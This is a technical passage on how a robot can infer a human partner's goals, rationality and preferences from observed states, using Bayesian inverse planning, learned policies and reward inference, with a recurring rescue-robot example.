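A mission plan may contain the goals, and a floor plan shows where people can walk, but neither shows how often people slip or choose badly. Watching people cross the rubble may not be enough to tell slips from bad choices, so someone has to measure one of the two rates directly, for example by asking volunteers to walk in a particular direction and counting how often they succeed.

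By listing goals, the robot also assumes that whatever it is watching has one. It would assign goal A the same 0.92 probability if an empty cart, rather than a person, rolled one square east at the junction. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, prove that every system can be interpreted as having goals and beliefs, although the interpretation may be trivial. For example, any behaviour is optimal for a goal that will be achieved whatever the system does. A high posterior therefore shows that one listed goal explains the movement better than the others, but not that the movement had a goal. Baker and colleagues propose adding a level to the model to compare goal-directed movement with other kinds, such as that of an inanimate object.

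### Distance as a shortcut

For each goal, the update requires only the probability that someone pursuing it would make the observed step. One way to calculate this probability is to plan with an assumed model of human behaviour. An approximation that takes less computation is to favour the goals closest to the person.

Distance can be one of several sources of evidence about a person's goal. Hoffman and colleagues describe a system by Jain and Argall for assistive robots, which must infer what a person wants from imperfect control signals. The system updates the probability of each goal using evidence such as the goal's proximity and the person's nonverbal actions, then picks the most probable goal. Lin and colleagues' baseline uses distance alone, measured along the shortest path the human could take to each task.

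Scoring goals only by distance leaves out how the person got to where they are. Suppose goal A is two squares east of the junction, goal B is six squares north of it, and the robot scores each goal by exp(−distance). The person takes one step north from the junction. A is now three squares away and B is five, so the scores favour A by e² to 1, giving A a probability of 0.88. The state-only update instead gives B a probability of 0.92, because someone heading for A would rarely go north.

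Scoring the change in distance would fix this example, since the step took the person closer to B and further from A. It wouldn't help if the goals were two tasks in the same room. Lin and colleagues also object that some domains have no meaningful distance, and that people may prioritize a task that is further away. Still, a distance score is reasonable when nobody has measured z or q, because it doesn't require them.

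A robot that has only a snapshot can't measure the change in distance. *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* (2023) presents a Bayesian method that infers an agent's goal from one state by considering how the agent might have got there. The researchers designed it to model human intuitions about goals, not to test whether those intuitions are correct.

### Policies learned from demonstrations

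A planner may also be a poor guide to how people behave. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) gives the example of someone who leaves home either for a grocery store to the northeast or for work to the southeast. Two routes to the store are equally short, but this person always takes the one that goes north through a park. If they set off east instead, they are probably going to work. A method that considers only the length of the route would rate the two destinations as about equally likely.

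The rule with q also treats one of two equally good actions as a mistake, because the planner has to pick a single best action. The Boltzmann model gives the two actions equal probabilities, but it wouldn't capture the preference for the park either.

GRAIL learns such habits by training a separate policy for each goal from demonstrations, using behaviour cloning, GAIL or adversarial IRL. To recognise a goal, it compares the action each policy would take with the action the person took:

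score(g) = −(1/T) Σ |π_g(sₜ) − aₜ|²

The sum runs over the T observed steps, and GRAIL picks the goal with the highest score. GRAIL therefore needs recorded actions both to train and to recognise a goal, so the rescue robot could not use it without modification.

Elhadad and colleagues tested the habit problem in a small grid with two goals. Their simulated walker had several shortest routes to each goal but always took the same one. After seeing 20% to 40% of a path, all three versions of GRAIL identified every goal correctly, while the baseline did no better than chance. The baseline used the approach from *Goal Recognition as Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which applies reinforcement learning to learn how valuable each action is for reaching each goal.

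Other experiments used six goals and compared efficient walkers with walkers that made needless turns before each move. The table shows the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 when every answer is correct.

| Walker | Share of path observed | Reinforcement learning baseline | GRAIL with behaviour cloning | GRAIL with GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient | 10% | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.58 |
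| Efficient | 30% | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| Needless turns | 10% | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Needless turns | 30% | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.79 |

Cloned policies helped with the inefficient walkers but did worse than the baseline with efficient ones. They needed only seven demonstrations per goal here, and 150 for a simulated robot arm. However, the researchers generated the training and test paths in the same way, so the training data contained the same habits as the test paths. Real people's habits are less regular, and a rescuer in an unfamiliar building may not have any.

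Learned policies could also be useful when no actions are recorded at recognition time. A robot could use them in the state-only update in place of the planner and human model, and still sum over the actions with a transition model.

With enough recordings of people with known goals, the robot could do without the transition model. The share of steps that people heading for B take in each direction is the likelihood of such a step under goal B, so the robot can count steps without needing z or q. But the counts apply only to the places where the robot collected them, while a planner can predict what people would do in a building nobody has entered.

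### From plan recognition to inverse planning

The state-only update grew out of *plan recognition*, the branch of AI that infers an agent's plan from its observed actions. Early work, such as Kautz and Allen's in 1986, used logic to find goals that the observed behaviour was necessary or sufficient to achieve. Later researchers replaced logic with probabilities. Baker and colleagues point out that several of these later systems had to be given the probability of each action under each goal or learn it from a large set of recorded behaviour. If we assume that people plan more or less rationally, a planner can compute these probabilities instead.

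*Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning* (2019) formally defines goal recognition, based on work by Ramírez and Geffner from 2009. The observer receives a description of the planning domain, an initial state, a set of candidate goals and a sequence of observations. Ideally, it returns only the true goal. The observations are actions, some of which may be missing. A typical problem is to infer which stack of blocks someone is building. In such puzzles, an action usually has only one possible result, so a complete sequence of states would also reveal the actions.

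States can even be more useful than actions for inferring a goal. *Goal Recognition as Reinforcement Learning* compares versions of its method that use only states or only actions. Both did well on two puzzles, but in a grid domain the action-only version reached an accuracy of 0.54 and a precision of 0.23. Every action there is the best one in about half of the states, so an observer who knows that someone chose north learns little without also knowing where they were standing.

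Baker and colleagues wrote down the sum over unseen actions in 2007, 17 years before Lin and colleagues. They explained that an observer sees actions only partially, through their effect on the agent's state. Every move in their mazes succeeded (z = 1), so the sum reduced to a single term. Lin and colleagues applied the sum to people whose moves can fail, and added the task tracker and a robot that acts on the result.

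### Inverse planning and human judgement

Baker and colleagues developed inverse planning as a theory of how people understand each other. Their 2009 study compared three versions of the theory against a simple rule that uses only the last move. The first version assumes a single fixed goal, the second allows the goal to change at any step, and the third allows one subgoal on the way to the final goal.

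Three experiments tested these models. In the first, participants rated the goals while a dot was still moving through a maze. In the second, 16 participants saw the whole path and then judged which goal the dot had been pursuing at an earlier point. In the third, 23 participants watched up to four complete paths and predicted which of two routes the same dot would take from a new starting point. The table shows how closely each model's answers correlated with the participants' average ratings.

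| Model | Judging during the movement | Judging in hindsight | Predicting a new route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Possible subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Last move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The last-move rule almost matched the best model in the first experiment because the last move and the whole path usually pointed to the same goal. The exceptions were mazes where a wall had a gap in it. In one, the quickest way to B was through the gap, but the dot walked round the end of the wall. Its next moves fitted A and B equally well, but participants rated A nearly twice as likely because the dot hadn't used the shortcut to B. The last-move rule gave the two goals almost equal ratings, while all three inverse planning models gave A a higher rating.

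When the dot then turned towards B, participants quickly changed their minds. The fixed-goal model still rated A as more likely, because it could only treat the turn as one unlikely action after many likely ones.

Lin and colleagues' update also assumes that a person's goal stays fixed until they finish a task, so it reacts slowly if they change their mind halfway. Suppose the robot gives A a probability of 0.999 when the colleague turns north, and each step north favours B by 11.6 to 1, as at the junction. The robot then needs three steps to conclude that B is more likely than A.

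The 2007 paper's solution is for the observer to move a share γ of each goal's probability to the other goals before each update, in case the person has changed their mind. With two goals and γ at 0.1, this first lowers the probability of A from 0.999 to 0.90, so a single step north is then enough to make B more likely. But the robot can never become quite certain. Even if every step goes east, the probability of A levels off at about 0.99 on the dry floor and 0.91 on the rubble.

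No single version of the model worked best in all three experiments. The version that allowed the goal to change was best for judging a dot's current goal, but it was poor at predicting the dot's route from a new starting point because it predicted further arbitrary goal changes. A robot that has to anticipate a person's future routes as well as their current goal may therefore need a model that includes subgoals.

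The more recent *Human Goal Recognition as Bayesian Inference* (2024) supports the general approach. It found that a Bayesian model with an online planner, which plans while acting instead of working everything out beforehand, explained people's judgements well. Observed actions influenced those judgements most, followed by timing. Whether a goal could be achieved mattered mainly before participants had seen any actions. A state-only record with timestamps also includes timing, but Lin and colleagues' update doesn't use the length of the pauses between steps.

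### Goals proposed by language models

All these methods choose from a list of goals that somebody wrote in advance. Some researchers now use large language models to write the list, score the goals on it, or both.

*Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) uses a language model to generate the hypotheses and inverse planning to weigh them. In one example, Carol must choose a restaurant for Alice's surprise party without asking what Alice likes. The system generates 20 hypotheses about Alice's tastes from a description of their workplace, then updates the probability of each after reading what Alice does. It gives the highest probability to her true preferences, while a baseline without inverse planning does not.

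The inverse planning step matters because an action isn't always evidence of a preference. If a town has only one restaurant, eating there doesn't show that someone likes the food. Similarly, if a corridor has only one exit, a rescuer's use of it doesn't reveal their goal. Bayes' rule accounts for this automatically, since every hypothesis gives the only available choice the same probability.

Conversation can also suggest new goals. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) describes an earlier system called GOOD, which keeps probabilities for goals written in ordinary language. After each turn of a dialogue, a language model role-plays a user with each candidate goal to estimate how likely that user would have been to say those words. The system then updates the probabilities and adds or removes goals. It relies entirely on dialogue, so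 it would learn nothing from someone who doesn't talk.

Another option is to replace the human model with a language model. In *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025), a language model estimates how likely each observed action is, given a goal and the person's beliefs. This could save the designer from choosing q, but it requires a record of the actions as well as the states.

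*Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) tests a simpler setup in which a language model scores a given list of goals directly from the observed actions. In one block-stacking problem, the model correctly identified the intended stack from the order of the moves. In another, it was given only one action and scored all the goals equally, on the grounds that one action wasn't enough to tell them apart.

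A language model could also propose possible goals for the rescue robot to consider, using a description of the building and the emergency. The robot would then have to solve a new planning problem for each proposed goal before it could apply the state-only update. It would also need to keep the colleague's whole path in memory. The ordinary update can discard old states because the probabilities of the existing goals already reflect that evidence. When a goal is added later, the robot has to calculate how likely every recorded move would have been under that goal to compare it fairly with the others.

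## Using a goal estimate and finding its errors

After each of its colleague's steps, the rescue robot has a probability for every task on the list, but it still has to decide where to go. If treatment has a probability of 0.99, the robot can leave the patient to its colleague. Early in a search, the robot has to move even though the probabilities are rarely that clear.

### Four ways to act on an uncertain goal

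Suppose the robot can take the west corridor, the east corridor or the stairs. The value of each choice depends on which task the colleague has chosen:

| Colleague's task | Probability | West corridor | East corridor | Stairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment | 0.40 | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| Evacuation | 0.35 | 20 | 100 | 80 |
| Search | 0.25 | 20 | 100 | 80 |

One rule is to act on the most likely goal. Here that goal is treatment, so the robot goes west. But there is a 60% chance that the colleague has chosen something else, in which case west is the worst choice.

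Another rule is to take the action that is most likely to be best. Going east is best if the colleague is evacuating or searching, and the probabilities of those two goals add up to 0.60, so the robot goes east. This rule does not account for how much the robot loses if it chooses wrong.

The robot can allow for such losses by weighting the value of each action by the posterior. West is then worth 52 on average, east 68 and the stairs 80. The stairs are never the best choice, but they are always a good one. This rule picks the action a with the largest

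Σ P(g) Q_g(s, a)

where the sum runs over the goals g. Q_g(s, a) is the total reward the robot can expect after taking action a in state s, if the colleague's goal is g and the robot knows it from then on.

The robot may not actually know the goal from then on. Suppose the colleague is equally likely to be heading for A or B, and the robot should do the other task. The right choice earns 90 points and the wrong one 40, so setting off at once earns 65 on average. Smoke hides the colleague from view. The robot can wait, which loses 2 points, or climb to a gallery with a clear view, which loses 4.

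The weighting rule gives waiting a value of 88 and the gallery a value of 86 because it assumes that the robot will know the goal after its next action, whatever that action is. The robot therefore waits, learns nothing, and waits again when it repeats the calculation.

A robot that plans over the posterior avoids this problem. For each action, it works out what it could learn and how well it could choose afterwards. Waiting once and then setting off is worth only 63, while the gallery is still worth 86, so the robot climbs. The other three rules can't make this comparison because they don't predict how the posterior will change.

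Lin and colleagues (2025) do this by adding the posterior to the state. In a maze with nine tasks, this *belief state* has 22 numbers: four coordinates for the two partners, nine digits for the finished tasks and nine probabilities. They prove that the belief state has the Markov property, so standard planning methods apply. Because the probabilities can take infinitely many values, the problem can't be solved exactly. The researchers instead train a neural network on simulated people to estimate the value of each action in any belief state.

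The robot in their maze always sees where the human is, so it doesn't need a gallery. It can still benefit from planning ahead, for instance by taking a route that suits two tasks until the human has passed the junction.

Some robots also influence what they will see. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026) describes robots that steer people towards *critical decision points*, which are states where different goals call for different actions. Each state is scored by how much the action probabilities differ between goals, summed over all pairs of goals. One suggested measure of this difference is the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. At the junction it is 0.8. A robot that sees only states needs to compare the probabilities of the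 next square instead, and on the rubble that distance is 0.44. A state where the action probabilities differ greatly may therefore be a poor place to infer goals from movement alone.

*I've Changed My Mind* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025), a related paper by the same group, shows how the steering can work. In its cooking task, nobody can repeat a step, so the robot does the steps that many recipes share and leaves the human with the steps that reveal the recipe. Both papers report that such robots identified goals sooner than the comparison methods.

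### Two experiments in simulated mazes

Lin and colleagues tested the weighting rule in 2024, in a maze with 32 cells and five tasks, and averaged the results over 100 runs. In each run, the human and the robot started from the same randomly chosen cell, and the simulated human had a random order of tasks and a rationality rate q of 0.8. Of the four robots compared, the one that always knew the human's goal earned the most reward, followed by the one that inferred it from the human's path, the one that inferred it from distances and the one that ignored the human.

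In one run, the human finished task 2 and then headed for task 5, although task 1 was nearby. As soon as the human's path indicated that task 5 was the likely goal, the robot went to task 1.

The researchers also varied q. With a high q, the robot that inferred the goal did about as well as the one that knew it. At q = 0.4, its reward fell sharply, almost to the level of the robot that ignored the human. One reason is that an erratic person's steps provide less evidence about the goal. The best action has a probability of 0.55 at q = 0.4, compared with 0.85 at q = 0.8. As a result, an average step on the dry floor at the junction provides only about a quarter as much evidence at q = 0.4 as at q = 0.8, measured by the log-likelihood ratio.

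The 2025 experiment compared all four rules in a maze with 64 states and nine tasks. The main comparison used 200 trials with random starting points, and the human had a q of 0.9. Lin and colleagues also varied z, the probability that a move goes in the chosen direction. The average rewards were:

| Rule | z = 0.95 | z = 0.85 | z = 0.75 | z = 0.65 | z = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan over the posterior | 775.21 | 754.34 | 728.36 | 694.51 | 639.03 |
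| Likeliest best action | 768.54 | 747.65 | 715.99 | 680.25 | 629.11 |
| Likeliest goal | 763.13 | 742.52 | 709.78 | 668.64 | 613.21 |
| Weight by the posterior | 764.52 | 742.72 | 711.67 | 676.68 | 609.83 |

Planning over the posterior scored highest at every level of slipping, but slipping affected scores much more than the choice of rule did. Lowering z from 0.95 to 0.55 reduced the belief planner's score by 136 points, while the largest gap between two rules in any column was 29. Poorer inference probably explains only part of that drop, because the robot slips too and both partners take longer to reach each task.

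To help show how much the inference contributed, the researchers also tested each rule with the human's true goal, with the inferred probabilities, and with no information, meaning equal probabilities throughout.

| Rule | True goal | Inferred goal | No information | Gain from inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan over the posterior | 776.07 | 775.21 | 773.42 | 1.79 |
| Likeliest best action | 768.98 | 768.54 | 763.38 | 5.16 |
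| Likeliest goal | 768.74 | 763.13 | 754.47 | 8.66 |
| Weight by the posterior | 769.21 | 764.52 | 754.79 | 9.73 |

Lin and colleagues conclude that implicit inference can be highly effective because it performs almost as well as knowing the true goal. However, the belief planner also performs almost as well with no information. Inference added only 1.79 points to its score, less than the penalty for a single step. Even without information, the planner scored higher than every other rule did with the true goal. Most of its advantage therefore came from better planning, probably because it also predicts which tasks the human will do later. Inference mattered more for the simpler rules. Knowing the goal would have added 14.27 points to the likeliest-goal rule's score, and inference added 8.66 of those.

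The 1.79-point difference may not show how much inference helps. The table has no standard errors, and if rewards varied between trials with a standard deviation of 20 points, a difference of this size between two averages of 200 trials could easily be chance. The planner also had some information about the human's goal, because its input still included the human's position, and someone standing next to a task will probably do it. With nine tasks to share, the robot can usually find something useful to do without knowing the human's goal. Inference would probably help more in a building with two urgent tasks at opposite ends.

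### Tests with people

The humans in both experiments were programs that chose their directions by the rule with q, which the robot also used to interpret them. The results therefore show that the method works when its human model is right, but not how well that model describes people.

Other researchers have tested intention inference with real participants, but often with more information than the rescue robot has. In *A Shared Control Framework for Mobile Robots with Planning-Level Intention Prediction* (2025), participants steered a small wheeled robot through a search-and-rescue task with three sub-goals while the system predicted their intentions and adjusted the robot's path. In *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026), 15 participants guided a robot arm towards one of two boxes 8 cm apart, so the first part of the movement was almost the same for both. Participants in both studies used a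 game controller, so both systems had a record of their commands.

*Hierarchical Intention Tracking with Switching Trees for Real-Time Adaptation* (2025) describes a study of human-robot collaboration with ten participants. Before the study, participants generally trusted a robot to help with simple tasks but were less willing to work with one. The researchers attributed this mainly to doubts about whether the robot could interpret human intentions accurately.

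### A wrong rationality rate

If q is 0, the human model gives each of the n actions a probability of 1/n, whatever the goal. The likelihood of a step from s to s′ is then

(1/n) Σ P(s′ | s, a)

The sum is over the actions and does not depend on the goal, so every goal has the same likelihood. That likelihood cancels when Bayes' rule rescales the results, and the posterior stays equal to the prior however long the robot watches.

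Setting q too high is more dangerous, because it makes the robot too confident. Suppose the robot assumes a q of 0.8 and its colleague's real q is 0.4. After one step east on the dry floor, the robot gives goal A a probability of 0.92 instead of the correct 0.77. After two steps east, it gives 0.99 instead of 0.92.

A wrong q often leaves the order of the goals unchanged. If moves never fail and the goals start with equal probabilities, the likeliest goal is the one for which the person has most often taken the best action. This is true for any q above 0, so the error doesn't affect the likeliest-goal rule. It can still affect the weighting rule and the belief planner, because they use the probabilities themselves.

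If q is too high, the usual sign is that confident estimates are wrong too often. The designer can estimate q from people whose goals are known, if z is also known, and should choose a low value when in doubt. Dieckow and Murena (2026), in *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, found a similar asymmetry for a program that gives advice, which did worst when it greatly overestimated how often users accepted its suggestions.

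Their simplest example shows that even perfect advice can do harm. A user can go left for a guaranteed 0.5 points, or go right and face a second choice, where right earns 1 point and left loses 1. Without advice, this user goes left. Suppose an assistant always recommends going right, and the user accepts a quarter of its suggestions. If the user otherwise goes left at the first step and chooses at random at the second, the average score falls to 0.44. The users in the experiments were simulated too.

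In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) studied how accurate a human model has to be for reward inference. They found that an adversary can design a small error in the model that causes an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. Under assumptions they consider reasonable, however, the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model, so improving the human model also tightens the limit on how wrong the reward can be.

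### Missing goals and changes of mind

Someone heading for a place that isn't on the list will still seem to have a listed goal. Suppose the colleague at the junction takes three steps south on the dry floor, away from B and no closer to A. Each step has a probability of 0.07 under A and 0.05 under B. Starting from even odds, the robot ends up with a probability of 0.73 for A, although three steps south would be very unlikely under either goal. If the likelihoods before rescaling stay low under every goal, the right goal is probably missing from the list.

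When a person changes their mind, the steps fit one goal well up to some point and another goal well after that. The robot can recover faster if it moves a little probability between the goals before every update, as in Baker and colleagues' model, but this doesn't settle what to do with the earlier evidence.

Ghose and colleagues address that problem in their 2025 paper. Their robot has a set of action sequences for each of up to 30 recipes. When no recipe fits the actions it has tracked, it assumes the human has switched recipes. It then looks for a set of past actions that fits the newest one, dropping the most specialised actions first. For example, if someone who was making a salad reaches for chocolate, the robot has to find a recipe that uses chocolate and as many of the earlier steps as possible.

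This method uses recorded actions and checks only whether a sequence is possible. A person crossing the rubble toward A sometimes slips away from it, so a robot using this test could mistake a slip for a change of mind. A robot that sees only states would do better to compare probabilities over several steps.

### Beliefs, foresight and unseen context

A person can also make sensible choices based on false beliefs. Suppose the colleague is going to B by an eastern passage and doesn't know that the ceiling there has collapsed. The robot knows about the collapse, so it treats the colleague's steps east as evidence for A. The mistake becomes obvious when the colleague reaches the rubble and turns back.

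The state-only update can handle this because it uses a transition model in two places. The designer should calculate the policy π_g(a | s) from what the colleague believes about the building, but take P(s′ | s, a) from how people really move. The difficulty is finding out what the colleague believes.

*Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) estimates such beliefs by first recording people's actions on tasks with known goals. It then looks for the transition model under which those actions would have been close to optimal. One known task is not enough, because a belief that every action leads to the target would explain any behaviour on that task.

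Twelve people tested the method by playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft with three engines. They often crashed, as though they underestimated gravity, and the estimated model of how they believed the game worked ran more slowly than the real game. The system then used this model to infer where each player was trying to go, and fired the engines accordingly. Players succeeded significantly more often with this help, and their average agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale. The method needs recorded actions, and its models of what players believed had at most seven parameters, so learning someone's mental map of a building would be harder.

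Limited foresight causes similar mistakes. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a person in a grid who can see only a few steps ahead and heads for a nearby reward, unaware of a larger one further off. A robot that assumes the person plans far ahead concludes that the nearby reward is almost as good as the larger one. In the paper's simulations, assuming the wrong kind of irrationality harmed the inference far more than the irrationality itself did.

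In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) let the number of steps a person plans ahead vary with the situation. They used recorded actions from 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking on a simulated highway. In new episodes, their model correctly predicted 64.7% of actions for crossing and 71.8% for overtaking, compared with 54.9% and 62.9% for adversarial IRL, which assumes unlimited foresight. A rescue robot could also plan each goal's policy over a few steps instead of the whole route. If a colleague repeatedly walked straight towards a goal and into dead ends, that would suggest the robot should plan this way.

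Sometimes the person knows more than the robot; the colleague, for example, may have heard a cry for help through a wall. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of doctors who give treatment A to the quarter of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to everyone else. If the data omit blood pressure, B looks like the better treatment and the doctors seem to err 25% of the time. The rule with q would put their rationality rate at 0.5, although they never made a mistake.

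If people make different choices in what looks like the same state, the record may be missing something that affected those choices. Benac and colleagues assume that the experts acted almost optimally and calculate, for each episode, the smallest change to the reward that would explain their actions. A large change suggests that the record lacks something important, but the designer has to work out what it is and add it to the state, for example by giving the robot a microphone.

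The robot may also be wrong about which options the person had, for instance because it doesn't know that a door is locked. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) shows that in the worst case, such a robot treats the person's choice as the worst available and infers the opposite of what they want.

### Separating aims from errors

The remedies so far rely on knowing something about the person, such as how often they err or what they were trying to do in an earlier task. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that a robot can't learn both a person's aims and their typical errors from behaviour alone.

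They describe a person as a pair (p, R). R is the reward function, and p is a *planner*, a function that turns a reward into a policy. The human model in goal inference is a planner in this sense. A pair explains a policy π if p(R) = π. Any reward can be part of such a pair, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces π regardless. For a colleague who always goes east at the junction, the possible explanations include:

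- They want to reach A and choose well.
- They want to go east for its own sake.
- They want nothing in particular and go east automatically.
- They want to avoid A and always choose the worst action for doing so.

The last explanation reverses the signs of both the planner and the reward, and the two reversals cancel. A robot that relied on this explanation would try to keep its colleague away from A.

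Even with a correct human model, some ambiguity remains because potential shaping can add terms to a reward without changing behaviour. Observations in enough different environments can reduce this smaller ambiguity, but they can't resolve the larger one, between explanations that can each fit the person's behaviour everywhere.

The proof assumes that the observer already knows the person's entire policy, which is more than any record of states or actions could provide, so missing actions aren't the cause either. The argument applies to IRL with a complete joystick log as much as to the rescue robot.

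Choosing the simplest explanation can't distinguish wanting A from wanting to avoid it. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. A program that generates the policy needs only a few more instructions to produce the explanation "goes east automatically", so that explanation is close to the simplest possible. Reversing the signs also takes only a few instructions, so wanting A and wanting to avoid it are about equally simple.

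They also conjecture that a realistic account of someone's aims and biases would take a much longer program. This is the weakest part of the case, because even if a realistic account is long, that doesn't show that a shorter program could produce the same behaviour. Similar reasoning would suggest that simplicity can't help physicists separate the laws of nature from the initial conditions of the universe. But this objection doesn't address the reversed signs.

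Accurate predictions don't help to choose between these explanations, because they all predict the same behaviour. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a later post about the paper, compares the problem with two physical theories that make identical predictions. A physicist can use either theory, but a robot meant to help someone needs the right explanation, because what helps a person who wants to reach A hinders a person who wants to avoid it.

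Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that the problem is hopeless. People constantly judge one another's aims and mistakes, and they often agree, so they must share assumptions that don't come from the observations. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*. Goal inference makes one whenever it sets q above 0, which assumes that people choose the best action more often than any other. Watching the colleague can't prove this, but it is a safe assumption about a trained rescuer. Hong and colleagues' result suggests that such assumptions may only need to be approximately right.

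Assumptions can also come from tasks with known goals. In a simulation by Reddy and colleagues, a method that estimated a person's reward and beliefs together did better than chance, but much worse than one that first learned the beliefs from such tasks.

### Checking the estimates

A designer can still catch many errors before anyone relies on the robot. One way is to check the robot's *calibration*. When it gives a goal a probability of 0.9, that goal should be correct about 90% of the time. The next task the colleague finishes usually shows what their goal was, so this check doesn't require recorded actions. It works best in trials where the robot only watches, because if the robot takes over a task, the designer can't tell whether the colleague was going to do it.

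With the wrong q from the earlier example, the robot would report 92% confidence after one step east but be right 77% of the time. In 100 separate cases, a calibrated robot reporting 92% would be right about 92 times, give or take 3, so the error would be easy to see. Several steps from the same walk don't count as separate cases. Calibration isn't enough, because a robot that always reports how often people choose each task is perfectly calibrated but learns nothing from watching them.

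The designer should therefore also test predictions on *held-out* data, which played no part in building the model. Kim, Jeong and colleagues held out 8 of their 40 street maps and 4 of their 22 traffic scenarios, which is a harder test than holding out single moments from familiar scenes. For a state-only record, the model should predict the next position. A common score is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the actual next position, so lower is better.

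Suppose people with a q of 0.4 are known to be heading for A. On the dry floor, the correct model scores 1.21, a model that gives all four directions equal probability scores 1.39, and the model with q at 0.8 scores 1.41. The model with q at 0.8 is so overconfident that it predicts people's steps slightly worse than the equal-probability model, which doesn't use their goal at all.

Finally, the designer can add an "other" goal to the list to cover goals nobody thought of. In the simplest version, "other" gives every direction a probability of 0.25. With a prior of 0.1 for "other" and 0.45 each for A and B, three steps south on the dry floor raise "other" to 0.88. With the original list, the same steps gave A a probability of 0.73. Adding "other" has little effect when the colleague does have a listed goal, and A still reaches 0.99 after three steps east.

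On the rubble, the same three steps south raise the probability of "other" only to 0.22, because people heading for A often slip south. Steps west are stronger evidence for "other" there, since someone heading for A seldom takes them. Once "other" becomes the most likely goal, the robot can ask its colleague what they are doing. If it can't ask, it can choose its own tasks as if it were working alone.

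## Inferring rewards and costs from states alone

With an "other" goal, the robot can detect that its list is incomplete, but not what the colleague wants instead. Sometimes nobody can write a useful list because the person's preferences are matters of degree. A household robot, for example, has to learn how much its owner minds broken vases, worn carpets and noise. It therefore has to estimate a reward function or, equivalently, a *cost function*, which scores what the person tries to avoid.

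In principle, the sum over unseen actions works for rewards too. For a recorded sequence of states and a candidate reward R,

P(states | R) = P(s₀) × Π Σ P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, a) π_R(a | sₜ)

The product Π is over the steps, the sum is over the possible actions, and π_R is the policy of someone with reward R. There are now infinitely many candidate rewards, so an algorithm starts from a guess and repeatedly adjusts the reward's weights to make the recorded states more probable, much as maximum entropy IRL does.

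This formula requires a complete sequence of states, a known transition model and a person whose choices depend only on the current state. Researchers have found ways to estimate a reward when one of these requirements isn't met.

### Working backwards from one state

When a robot arrives in a house, it can see only the current state of the house, not what people did there before. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov et al., 2019) points out that this state already contains evidence of what people want, because they have been arranging the house to suit themselves. In the paper's main example, Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase in the way. Alice has been walking around the room without breaking the vase, so she probably cares about it.

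Their algorithm, *Reward Learning by Simulating the Past* (RLSP), treats everything before the observed state as missing data. If θ stands for the weights of the reward, the likelihood is

P(observed state | θ) = Σ P(s₀) × Π π_θ(aₜ | sₜ) × P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

where the sum runs over every history of T steps that ends in the observed state. For each history, the algorithm works out how ordinary IRL would change the weights if that history were a recorded demonstration. It then averages these changes, giving more influence to histories that are more probable under the observed state and the current weights.

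Suppose three equally short routes cross a room, and one of them goes through a vase. Someone who doesn't mind breaking the vase picks a route at random, so the vase survives each crossing with probability 2/3. Someone who does mind always goes round it. After one crossing, the vase is 1.5 times as likely to be intact if the person minds breaking it, and after ten crossings it is 58 times as likely. A carpet on one of the routes looks the same whether or not anyone has walked on it, so it provides no evidence about whether people like carpets.

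The robot therefore has to know how long people have been active. It also needs a transition model, a distribution over starting states and a list of the features that might matter, such as the number of broken vases. Shah and colleagues call the known transition model and hand-written features unrealistic. Without a transition model, however, the robot would struggle to distinguish what people had caused from what would have happened anyway.

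They tested RLSP in small grid worlds where the robot's instructions left out something Alice wanted. One alternative method penalised any change to the features of the initial state. Another, *relative reachability*, penalised changes that made other states harder to reach. The table shows which robots did what Alice wanted when RLSP knew her starting state.

| What the instructions left out | Instructions only | Penalty for any change | Relative reachability | RLSP |
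|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don't break the vase | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Don't break the vase or the moving toy train | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Collect apples | No | No | No | Yes |
| Keep the train supplied with batteries | No | No | No | Yes |
| Don't break a vase far from Alice's route | No | Yes | Yes | No |

The penalty for any change led the robot to break the toy train immediately, since a moving train changes position. RLSP gave the train's position no weight because it could be explained without Alice's preferences. In the apple world, the basket had been empty and now held two apples, so the RLSP robot inferred that Alice wanted more and went to pick them.

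RLSP failed in the last world because Alice would not have walked near the vase even if she hadn't cared about it. It succeeded when the researchers replaced the known starting state with a uniform distribution over starting states. Some of the possible routes then went past the vase, so the fact that it was unbroken became evidence that Alice cared about it.

The robot's inferences also depend on how long a history it assumes. If the assumed history is too short, the robot remains unsure what Alice wants. If it is too long, an intact vase becomes stronger evidence that she wants it intact, but two apples become evidence that she doesn't care much about apples, since she could have picked many more in that time.

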